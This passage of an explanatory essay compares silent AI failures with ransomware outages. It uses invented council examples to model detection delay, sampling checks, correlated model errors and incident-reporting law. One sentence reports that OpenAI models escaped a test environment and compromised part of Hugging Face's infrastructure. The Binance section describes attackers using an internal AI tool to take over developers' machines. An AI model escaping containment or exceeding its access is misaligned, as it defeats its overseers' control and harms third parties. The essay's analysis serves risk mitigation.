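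The Detroit payment went to Robert Williams, whom police had arrested for shoplifting after a false face match. The city also agreed to change how its police use facial recognition (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than it paid in compensation, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Much of this is presumably money that the government was never entitled to and has since returned or stopped demanding. The early savings were therefore partly money taken from people on benefits and later repaid.

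The delay isn't universal. West Midlands Police faced public criticism within weeks of the fan ban, and the chief constable left office within three months. The ban affected a club and a community that could get the attention of newspapers and ministers. A claimant with an unexplained debt usually has to find a lawyer, a reporter or thousands of others in the same position before the operator has to deal with her loss.

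## What changes when nobody notices and nobody attacked

A ransomware gang has to reveal its attack to collect a ransom. When an AI system starts giving wrong answers, nobody alerts the operator. There is usually no criminal behind the failure either, so the operator has nobody to report to the police and may itself be to blame. These two differences can occur separately, and each changes how harm spreads.

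### A short outage and a long error

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions each working day for a public service. The system goes offline for 20 working days, and staff can make only 300 decisions a day by hand. Each day another 700 people have to wait, so 14,000 cases are delayed by the end of the outage. The service can identify these cases because they are in a queue.

Now suppose the system keeps running but gets 2% of its decisions wrong, and nobody who could stop it notices for 500 working days, or about two years. In that time it makes 500,000 decisions, 10,000 of them wrong. Unless the wrong ones have some feature in common, staff must recheck all 500,000 to find them. At 300 a day, that would take more than six years.

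| Invented service, 1,000 decisions a day | Offline failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Working days before it ends | 20 | 500 |
| Decisions delayed or wrong each day | 700 | 20 |
| Total delayed or wrong | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases that staff must go through | 14,000 | 500,000 |

The time between the start of a failure and its recognition by someone able to stop it is the detection delay. In this example, the totals match after a detection delay of 700 working days, when the silent failure has also affected 14,000 decisions. If staff can handle a share *h* of the work by hand, the outage lasts *T* days and the error rate is *e*, the totals match after *D* days, where

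D = (1 − h) × T ÷ e

The number of decisions a day cancels out, so the answer is the same for a small council and a national agency, but it does depend on the error rate. At 1% the totals match after 1,400 days, and at 10% after 140. Michigan's system was wrong in 93% of the fraud accusations it made on its own, and at that rate the totals would match in 15 days. A delay of about two years is plausible, since Michigan let its system make those accusations for 22 months.

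Counting cases ignores how long each one lasts. Suppose the restored system can make 1,100 decisions a day, so the service handles new cases at once and clears 100 old ones a day. The backlog then takes 140 working days to clear, and the people in it wait a combined 1.1 million days. In the silent failure, wrong decisions stand for an average of 250 days before anyone notices, for a total of 2.5 million days. By this measure, the silent failure overtakes the outage after about 335 days, rather than the 700 days it takes when counting cases. Each extra day of delay adds new wrong decisions and prolongs all the old ones, so doubling the detection delay quadruples the total.

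Neither calculation includes severity. A late decision about a parking permit does little harm, while a wrong one about home care could leave someone unable to wash. Some wrong decisions benefit the person concerned, although the operator may later ask for the money back. Others do all their harm on the first day. The totals therefore can't show which failure is worse, but they show why the detection delay matters even when a system is right 98% of the time.

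Random checks could shorten the delay with little extra work. If staff rechecked 20 randomly chosen decisions each day, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one wrong decision within ten days. After 50 days they would have checked 1,000 and found about 20 errors, enough to estimate the error rate at roughly 1% to 3%. But this assumes that they can recognise a wrong decision.

### Why wrong answers pass for right ones

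A wrong answer from an AI system usually looks like a right one, such as a score in the normal range or a tidy summary. If the system gave no answer, the result would be a small outage. Someone would have to handle the case by hand and could notice the problem.

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer a factual question they can't answer correctly. One test measures how often they guess instead. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and its GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. A few weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

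Each percentage is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gives about 18 wrong answers and declines about 12 times. The test covers general knowledge, and a system that reads a claimant's file may behave differently. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, so a public body that chose a model on accuracy alone could easily get one that rarely declines.

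Appeals are another way to find errors, but many people with a wrong decision never appeal. They may not know it is wrong, or they may lack the time or the documents to prove it. Suppose 5% of people with wrong decisions and 1% of people with correct ones appeal in the invented service. The service then receives about 11 appeals a day, and only one concerns a real error. A manager who sees ten of the eleven appeals fail could reasonably conclude that the system is working well.

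Even a successful appeal may correct only one case. The person who wins it can't stop the system, so the detection delay lasts until someone who can stop it learns of the problem. Even then, the harm may continue. Australian officials had legal advice against Robodebt's method before the scheme began, so earlier detection alone would not have protected its victims.

### What a reviewer can catch

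Many operators rely on staff to check the AI's advice, but staff may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. A reviewer who sees the answer first may look for reasons to agree with it, especially when many other cases are waiting. Staff involvement didn't make fraud findings reliable in Michigan, where the state overturned nearly half of the staff-assisted findings it reviewed.

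Reviewers catch more errors when they have evidence that the system lacked. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, for example, staff could check whether a parent still had a job in Britain. A reviewer who sees only the travel data that led to the system's error is much less likely to spot it.

The benefit of a second opinion depends on how often both reviewers make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for one AI model checking another, and it works equally well for a person checking an AI. Suppose the AI wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and a reviewer working alone would wrongly accept 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only 0.5% of the false claims. If all the reviewer's mistakes fall on claims that the AI also gets wrong, both accept 5%, or ten times as many. In general,

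both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the mistakes, which is zero if they are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.25, 2.1% of the false claims would get past both the AI and the reviewer, about four times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated. A reviewer who always agrees with the AI catches none of its mistakes, however skilled they would be on their own.

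That is about the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues found between the written answers of 15 openly available models that judged the same true and false statements. On average, a pair of models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made their mistakes less alike but hardly reduced the number of false statements that both accepted.

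The researchers also tested a way to find some of these errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its reverse. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It missed the rest because the models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent. A benefits office could ask a model whether a claimant is eligible and, separately, whether she is ineligible. If the answers contradicted each other, the office would know one was wrong, but consistent answers could still both be wrong.

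People may give a more independent second opinion than another model does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models made so many of the same mistakes that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. Kohli calculated an equivalent figure of between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators.

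That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because a panel of people defined the right answers. The people compared with the models also hadn't seen an AI's answer. An operator could keep reviewers' judgments similarly independent by having them decide a sample of cases before seeing the AI's advice. This takes longer than approving a finished answer, but it also shows how often the reviewers and the AI disagree.

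### The same mistake in many offices

The same error can also occur in several organisations. Suppose two housing offices each wrongly refuse 2% of eligible applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, both offices will wrongly refuse only one eligible applicant in 2,500. If they use the same model on the same information, that could rise to one in 50. An applicant wrongly refused by one office would then get the same result from the other, because both refusals have the same source, which is known as a common-cause failure.

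Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each organisation that uses it, because the organisations' mistakes now coincide. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied the effect on individuals, some of whom may get a bad result from every organisation. They proposed that systems built from the same components would treat the same people badly. In their experiments, sharing training data made this worse, but the results for systems built on the same large model were mixed.

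Buying AI models from different companies offers less protection than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

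Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One likely reason, suggested by *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), is that developers train their models on much of the same public internet. The paper found that forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

Law is closer to the work of a public office. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which model that was.

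Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often all of them fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as expected from the similarities between pairs. A computer marked the answers, so a wrong answer key or an awkward format could account for some of the 17, but agreement among many models is still weaker evidence than it looks.

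These tests mostly measure the proportion of mistakes that models have in common. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so the number of people harmed could fall even as that proportion rises. The tests also use exam questions, which differ from benefit claims. Two councils that use the same model may give it different instructions and documents, which could make their errors less alike.

Kim and colleagues came closer to a real decision by having 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions. They then simulated 20 employers, each using a model chosen at random and interviewing its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews at all. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not all be error. But applying to more employers helped applicants much less than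 one would expect.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the hiring market it models, shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. This makes sense for jobs, because when an employer wrongly rejects one applicant, another usually gets the post. But if a benefits office wrongly refuses a disabled woman's claim, nobody else in need receives the money, which stays with the government.

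One advantage of a shared error is that a single discovery can help everyone. If one council finds that its note-writing tool leaves out women's health problems, others with the same tool can check their own files, but only if the council tells them.

### No attacker to blame

An attacker can choose a bad moment for the victim, and some gangs look for organisations that can't tolerate an interruption. Nobody chooses when an accidental AI failure happens. It might begin when a supplier changes the model or an office redesigns a form that the system reads. Nobody chooses the victims either, but the same groups can suffer repeatedly because learned systems tend to do worse with people unlike those in their training examples.

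A silent AI failure comes with no ransom demand, so the operator is spared a painful decision about whether to pay by a deadline. But a ransom demand also prompts the operator to call investigators, lawyers and insurers within hours. The first sign of a silent failure may be one claimant's letter about one payment. The letter goes to the complaints team, whose job is to settle that complaint, and nobody calls an investigator.

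People also see the operator differently when there is no criminal. Ransomware victims often found their clients sympathetic, but an operator that has wrongly accused people of fraud can't expect the same, because its own system caused the harm. It may be able to blame its supplier, but the supplier can reply that the operator should have checked the results. Two police forces in North Dakota similarly blamed each other after a false face match.

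This gives operators a reason to stay quiet. According to MacColl and colleagues, even ransomware victims rarely share their experiences, whether for legal reasons, to protect their reputation, or because they fear the criminals. An operator that caused a silent failure has no gang to fear, but it may have more to lose in court because the people it harmed can sue.

An operator whose AI model fails has a better chance of keeping the failure secret than a ransomware victim does. A ransomware gang may name its victim on a leak site, and customers can see that the service is down. If an operator quietly corrects a faulty model, perhaps nobody outside will ever know that past decisions need checking. A legal duty to report incidents may help, but only once someone inside has recognised the incident. Nobody can say how common such concealment is, because successfully hidden failures don't appear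 in any public record.

### What backups and off switches can't do

A good backup restores the operator's correct records after a ransomware attack, but after a silent failure the backup also contains the wrong decisions, because the system saved them like any others. In the invented service, restoring the records from before the fault would remove 490,000 correct decisions along with the 10,000 wrong ones. If the model was faulty from its first day, there is no earlier version to restore.

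Correcting the records doesn't undo what people did because of them. The tax office may already have taken a claimant's refund, and her landlord may have evicted her. Another agency may hold its own copy of the false finding. A hospital can rebook postponed operations once its systems are restored, but Angela Lipps can't get back the five months she spent in jail.

Switching the system off prevents new wrong decisions but causes an outage. In the invented service, it would prevent 20 wrong decisions a day and delay 700 others. If delay and error were the only concerns, switching off would be worthwhile only if a wrong decision did at least 35 times as much harm as a late one. A false fraud finding could easily be that much worse than a late payment, but a slightly wrong payment that staff can correct next month probably isn't.

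Operators often have a third option, which is to have staff take over only the refusals and accusations. Suppose these make up 100 of the 1,000 daily decisions. Staff who can make 300 decisions a day could handle all 100 while the system continues approving the rest. Nobody would wait longer, and no one would lose money over a refusal or accusation made by the computer alone. Some wrong approvals would continue, so this works best where they do little harm. It wouldn't work for a system that clears patients to go home, since a wrong approval there could be fatal.

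### The Binance theft

The contrast with ransomware is less clear in practice. Intruders also hide, as they did for eight weeks in Ireland's health service. Attacked companies sometimes conceal what happened, and criminals can use or tamper with AI tools. The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, involved both a long intrusion and an AI tool.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes Binance's account, which begins in June 2026, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance found the infection, replaced his computer and reset his passwords. By then, the attackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September, they approached a second engineer about a job at a company that didn't exist. After several interviews, they asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

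On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others. The losses were about $6.3 billion. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies the accusation.

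The Binance hack wasn't ransomware, and the AI tool played a limited part in it. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the use of the victim's own AI tool was new, but the other steps were all established techniques that didn't need AI. A company that gives such a tool wide access to its systems may be giving the same access to anyone who takes over an employee's computer.

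The intruders were active for nearly five months, but Binance's customers could use their accounts normally until the theft, and Irish patients received their usual care during the eight weeks before the encryption. Attackers can use their time hidden in a network to prepare greater harm, but people outside usually suffer little until the end. A silent failure, by contrast, can harm someone on its first day. Spying and data theft are exceptions among attacks, because an intruder can do harm just by reading the files.

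The June infection also shows that people can notice a symptom without recognising the failure behind it. Binance sensibly dealt with one infected computer, but the attackers kept going. An office makes a similar mistake when it corrects one claimant's payment without asking why it was wrong.

Segal points out another obstacle to detection. An engineer who suspects that a job interview was fake can report it only by admitting that he was looking for another job. Segal doesn't claim this happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. The same promise would help in a public office, where a caseworker may have approved dozens of AI summaries without reading them.

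### Lost availability and lost integrity

Whether there was an attacker and whether anyone noticed are separate questions. Which property the system has lost is a better guide to how harm will spread. It may have lost availability, which means people can't use it, or integrity, which means they can use it but can't trust the results.

| | Lost availability | Lost integrity |
|---|---|---|
| With an attacker | Hackney Council, Ireland's health service | Binance's transfer service |
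| Without an attacker | The CrowdStrike outage | Michigan's false fraud findings |

Binance belongs on the right because its transfer service kept running and carried out transactions nobody at the company had authorised. The company noticed the theft quickly because billions of dollars were missing. People can therefore notice a loss of integrity, but someone has to compare the result with the truth, which is much easier with a wallet balance than with a social worker's note.

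The CrowdStrike outage spread harm much as ransomware does, though it had no attacker. If a criminal secretly altered blood test results at a laboratory, the police would have someone to pursue, but the laboratory's other problems would resemble Michigan's. It would have to work out when the errors began, recheck every result since then, and find the patients whose doctors had acted on the wrong ones.

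Lost integrity can also lead to lost availability, and vice versa. When Binance discovered the theft, it stopped deposits and withdrawals while it carried out checks, according to its *Security Incident Update*. When Irish hospitals lost the use of their computers and fell back on handwritten laboratory forms, any mistake could remain in a patient's record after the computers were working again.

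## How to map an AI failure, step by step

The harm graphs that researchers draw for ransomware show which harm led to which, but not how long each step took, how many people it affected or how good the evidence for it is. A map of an AI failure needs these details, because the failure may last for years and readers will want to know when somebody could have stopped it. Existing tools for recording AI incidents supply some of them.

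### What AI incident records contain

Several public databases collect reports of harm caused by AI systems, and *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of the dangers of AI-generated speech, describes how they classify these reports. The AI Incident Database has a framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that covers harm to physical health, finances, infrastructure, the environment and human rights, among other things. One incident can have several harms, and the recorded harms can change over time, which suits silent failures because their victims may come forward years apart.

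The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own monitor. It classifies harm by type, severity, scope and geographic scale, and distinguishes actual harm from potential harm.

These records cover people outside the operator. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) defines harm as damage to "third-parties", which leaves out the operator's losses. This definition is reasonable for a public database, but a map also needs the operator's losses, because harm can spread back to the operator when victims sue.

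The bigger gap is that none of these schemes, as described, has a place to record that one harm led to another. An entry on Angela Lipps, whom police jailed after a false face match, could list the loss of her liberty and her house, but it wouldn't show that she lost the house because her bills went unpaid while she was in jail.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) adds types of victim and records how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. For example, a late payment and an eviction may both be financial harms, but only the late payment is easy to reverse.

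*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) puts harms in a sequence. Someone develops an AI system, it becomes available, and someone uses it in a way that could do harm. The use causes an initial harm, which leads to a further impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs when he gets into the company's files, and the further impact occurs if the company makes arms and he sells its secrets to a foreign state.

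Bernardi and colleagues also sort protective measures by where they interrupt this sequence. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, for example by making staff's contact details harder to find. Defence tries to stop that use from causing the initial harm, for example by training staff to recognise such emails. Remedy limits what follows the initial harm. For instance, the company could have put false documents among the real ones.

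These stages differ from the three orders of ransomware harm, which depend on who suffers. When a council wrongly refuses a tenant's benefit, her loss is second-order because she is outside the council, but it may also be the initial harm. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that in an accident the choice of initial harm is fairly open. In the tenant's case, it could be the computer's wrong result, the refusal or the missed rent. Two people mapping the same failure should therefore agree on a starting point first.

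### Whether to borrow from cybersecurity

No published work seems to apply ransomware's orders of harm to AI failures, so the procedure below is a new, untested adaptation. There also seems to be no direct published debate about using cybersecurity methods for AI harms, though some existing work is relevant.

Khan and Prithula use a single list of harms for cybersecurity, AI and other fields, which supports borrowing cybersecurity terms to describe AI failures. A tenant who can't pay her rent has the same problem whether a criminal or a faulty model caused it, so it makes sense to describe her loss in the same words.

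Causes are harder to establish for AI failures than for ransomware attacks. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's part in a harm is often indirect, diffuse and unpredictable. A ransomware investigator can usually start with a ransom note and a list of encrypted machines, while someone investigating a wrong benefit decision may have to work out whether the AI affected it at all. The arrows are still worth drawing, but because of this uncertainty it makes sense to grade the evidence for each one.

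A borrowed list of harms may also leave some out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, started with categories from general lists of harm. When the researchers tried these on a first set of cases, they found harms the lists couldn't describe properly, such as over-reliance on AI, and added them. Anyone adapting the ransomware list could do the same, and would probably need to add false accusations, which are rare in ransomware attacks but central to the cases in Michigan and Australia.

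The same study gives each incident one primary failure mode and doesn't count contributing failures. This keeps the totals simple, but it would be a poor way to map something like the Dutch benefits scandal, where officials, courts and a computer model all contributed.

### What the law requires organisations to report

Incident reports required by law could become a good source for such maps, but current laws leave out much of the harm to dependants. The broadest relevant duty is in Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. The main duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, which must report serious incidents to a national authority.

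An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists them as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Indirectly" matters for public services because a wrong result usually reaches people through an official's decision.

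Both offline and silent failures can qualify as incidents under the European Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the draft's examples include downtime, misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. There seems to be no final version yet.

The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the text, gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the operator becomes aware of the incident, so a silent failure could continue for two years without anyone missing a deadline.

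Many downstream harms would not be reportable. A late benefit payment isn't on the list, and distress counts only if it seriously damages someone's health. Under the draft guidance, an infringement of rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale, so one family's wrongful loss of benefits probably wouldn't qualify.

The infrastructure category is also narrow. Taylor Wessing explains that disruption is "serious" if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety, and "irreversible" if, for example, essential data are permanently lost or physical infrastructure must be rebuilt. If an AI failure had disrupted Ireland's health service as badly as the 2021 ransomware attack did, it might not have counted in this category, because the health service managed to decrypt its servers. Any serious harm to a patient's health could still have made the failure reportable.

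Some incidents go to other regulators instead. Where a sector such as finance or medical devices already has equivalent reporting rules, the AI Act requires a report only for infringements of fundamental rights. Someone counting harm from AI would have to consult several sets of records.

It's unclear when the duty to report incidents under Article 73 begins. The Future of Life Institute's text of the article gives 2 August 2026, but an amending law, described in the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For uses such as access to essential services, which would probably include sorting benefit claims, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Before the change became law, Pinsent Masons, another law firm, counted incident reporting among the duties that would move to late 2027. Article 73 itself wasn't postponed, but it's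 hard to see how a provider could have to report on a high-risk system before the rules for classifying it apply.

If a high-risk system intended for public bodies is already on the market when the rules start, its provider and the public body using it have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030.

The Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents, and Freshfields notes that the draft guidance does not cover this duty. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

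Two American state laws cover far fewer failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours. Both laws focus mainly on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither law requires a council to report anything, and thousands of wrong benefit decisions would almost certainly fall outside both.

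### The procedure

The first step is to describe the failure in one plain sentence and say whether the system went offline or gave wrong results. "The tool read four-weekly wages as weekly wages" is specific enough for people to know what to look for, whereas "the AI failed" is too vague. The description should also include when the failure began, when someone who could stop it recognised it, and when it ended. If nobody knows when it began, the description should give a range rather than a guess. If staff switched off a faulty system, the map needs a silent branch for the wrong results and an offline branch for the outage.

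The second step is to list the dependants before looking for harm, because the people who complain are rarely the only ones affected. Four questions help to find them:

- Who uses the service?
- Whose cases does the system help to decide?
- Which other organisations receive its results?
- Whom would it obstruct if it stopped?

The list should include people close to those affected, such as a tenant's children and landlord. It should also include other operators that use the same model, since their systems may have the same fault.

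The third step is to collect sources and draw the harms and arrows, using the coding rules that Pattnaik and colleagues developed for ransomware. Decisions and outside causes need a different shape from harms, so a reader can see, for instance, that a manager chose to keep the system running. Press reports may be enough for a famous outage, but a silent failure requires sources that are less public, such as appeal files, system logs and ombudsman decisions. Someone should also talk to the dependants themselves, whom the main ransomware interviews left out.

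Pattnaik and colleagues point out that it's hard to know how far downstream to trace the harm. One sensible rule is to stop where the evidence runs out or where nobody could still do anything to help. The map should show why it stops, because if the evidence ran out, there may be more harm to find.

The last step is to label each arrow with four things.

The time lag is how long the first harm took to cause the second. It shows how long someone had to prevent the second harm.

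The number affected should count people, and it should appear alongside the number who suffered the earlier harm. If 350 of 500 tenants who lost their benefit missed their rent, it's worth finding out how the other 150 paid. The numbers on different arrows shouldn't be added together, because the same tenant may be counted on several.

Each link can be given one of four grades for the strength of its evidence. A link is established if records or an independent investigation support it, and claimed if the only people who say so have an interest in it. It is refuted if someone checked and found it didn't hold, and unknown if nobody could tell. In Hackney, Miss B's underpaid benefit was established, while the effect on her mental health was claimed. Refuted links should stay on the map, or the next person may draw them again.

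The fourth label is who could have stopped the harm from spreading along the arrow, and at what point. An example is "the appeals officer could have checked other claims with the same type of payslip." "Better oversight" is too vague to count.

Blocking one path protects only the people whom the harm can't reach by another. If a wrong income figure has gone to two offices and one corrects it, the other still has the wrong figure. To test a proposed measure, one can cross out the arrow it would block and see who is still connected to the failure.

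### An invented council whose system goes offline

Suppose a council's housing benefit office has the workload from the earlier backlog example. It receives 100 new claims each working day, and its staff can handle 110 a day with an AI tool and 40 without it. The tool reads each claimant's documents, works out their income and marks the claim as probably eligible or probably ineligible. A caseworker then makes the decision, nearly always following the tool.

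The tool goes offline for 15 working days. Everyone at the council knows at once, and people already receiving benefit keep getting it. As before, 900 new claims are waiting when the tool returns, and staff need another 90 working days to catch up.

How this affects tenants depends on which claims staff handle first, a decision that a simple harm graph would leave out. If they take claims in order of arrival, about 10,500 claims are late, but by only four and a half working days on average and about nine at most. If they keep up with new claims and fit the old ones in when they can, only 900 are late, but by an average of more than ten weeks.

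The total waiting time is the same either way. But a landlord is much more likely to tolerate a nine-day delay than a ten-week one, so the council should generally handle claims in order of arrival, with exceptions for people in urgent need.

Suppose it does so. The map might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Offline branch | Time lag | People affected | Evidence | Where to cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
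| Tool offline → claim delayed | Same day | 10,500 | Established by queue records | Fallback |
| Claim delayed → rent missed | Up to two weeks | 200 | Established for 120, claimed by 80 | Interim payments |
| Rent missed → landlord threatens eviction | Two to four weeks | 40 | Established by landlords' letters | Notice to landlords |

The fallback is the best place to cut this branch because it comes before all the other harm. If practice and simpler forms let staff handle 70 claims a day by hand instead of 40, the queue would reach only 450 and take half as long to clear.

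Interim payments can help people who are still waiting for a decision on their claims. The council could pay part of the expected benefit to anyone without savings and adjust the amount later. Some people would turn out to be ineligible, so the council would have to decide in advance whether to ask for the money back.

A letter to landlords costs very little. It would explain that the council had caused the delay and say when it expected to decide the claim. Some landlords would ignore it, but others would presumably rather wait than look for a new tenant.

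### The same council when the tool is wrong

Now suppose the tool stays online but, after an update from its supplier, starts reading some four-weekly wages as weekly ones. A woman who earns £600 every four weeks, or £150 a week, appears to earn £600 a week. The tool marks her claim as probably ineligible, and a caseworker refuses it.

Before the update, the council correctly refused eight claims a day. It now refuses ten, two of them wrongly. Nobody recognises the fault for 250 working days, about a year. By then, 500 people have wrongly lost their benefit. The council also sends its income figures to a national agency, which cuts other benefits for some of the same people.

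| Silent branch | Time lag | People affected | Evidence | Where to cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages misread → claim refused | One day | 500 | Established by rechecking payslips | Sampling checks |
| Claim refused → rent missed | About a month | 350 | Established for 200, claimed by 150 | Appeals |
| Wages misread → other benefits cut | About two months | 180 | Established by the agency's records | Notice to the agency |
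| Rent missed → eviction | Six months or more | 12 | Established for 7, unknown for 5 with older debts | Notice to landlords and courts |

Sampling checks could have cut this branch earliest. Suppose a staff member rechecks two randomly chosen refusals a day. One in five refusals is wrong, so the chance of finding at least one error within ten working days is about 99%. By then, the tool would have harmed about 20 people instead of 500. If they instead chose two claims a day at random from all 100, the chance would be only about 33%. A small council should therefore concentrate its checks on the decisions that could do the most harm.

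The checker has to work from the original payslip, not the tool's income figure, and find out why any figure was wrong.

Monthly refusals would also have risen from about 160 to 200, more than chance would usually produce. A manager who watched the total could have noticed this without rechecking any claims. But if the tool had misread wages from its first day, the manager would have had no earlier total to compare it with.

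Appeals are slower. Suppose 5% of the people wrongly refused appeal, which is one every ten working days, and the council takes 60 working days to decide each appeal. If the council investigates the tool after the third successful appeal, it will start on about working day 90, when 180 people have been wrongly refused.

The council could start the investigation sooner by writing clearer letters and deciding appeals faster. If it tells the tenant only "you are not eligible", she has nothing to check. If it tells her that it believes she earns £600 a week, she can see the mistake immediately. If clearer letters raised the share who appealed to 20%, the investigation would start after about 135 wrong refusals. Deciding appeals in ten days instead of 60 would help more, because in this example the council loses more time deciding appeals than waiting for people to make them. The number would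 fall to about 80 even if only 5% appealed.

Once the council knows about the fault, staff can take over just the ten claims a day that the tool marks as probably ineligible. The tool can keep sorting the rest, because this fault only makes people look richer than they are and so doesn't cause wrong approvals.

Winning an appeal restores a tenant's housing benefit, but the national agency still has the wrong income figure. To stop harm from spreading through the agency, the council has to send it a notice that names the people affected, gives their correct incomes and asks it to reverse any decision based on the wrong figures. The council can do this quickly only if it has kept a record of where each figure went. Landlords and courts may need a notice as well, though it would come too late for the seven people evicted because of the fault.

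There is little direct evidence about how well these measures would work for AI failures. Bernardi and colleagues suggest similar ones, including checks on important AI decisions before anyone acts on them, but explicitly make no claims about their merits. The figures for the invented council show only how the measures would work if its staff did their part. A real council could test sampling checks by putting a few deliberately wrong claims among the refusals and counting how many the checker found.

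The council should also tell its supplier, because other councils may have installed the same update. If the council were in the EU and the high-risk rules already applied, it would have to do so immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance. The supplier's duty to report the fault to a national authority might then depend on whether 500 people at one council counted as a large-scale infringement of rights. Even if the law didn't require a report, a warning from the supplier could protect tenants elsewhere.
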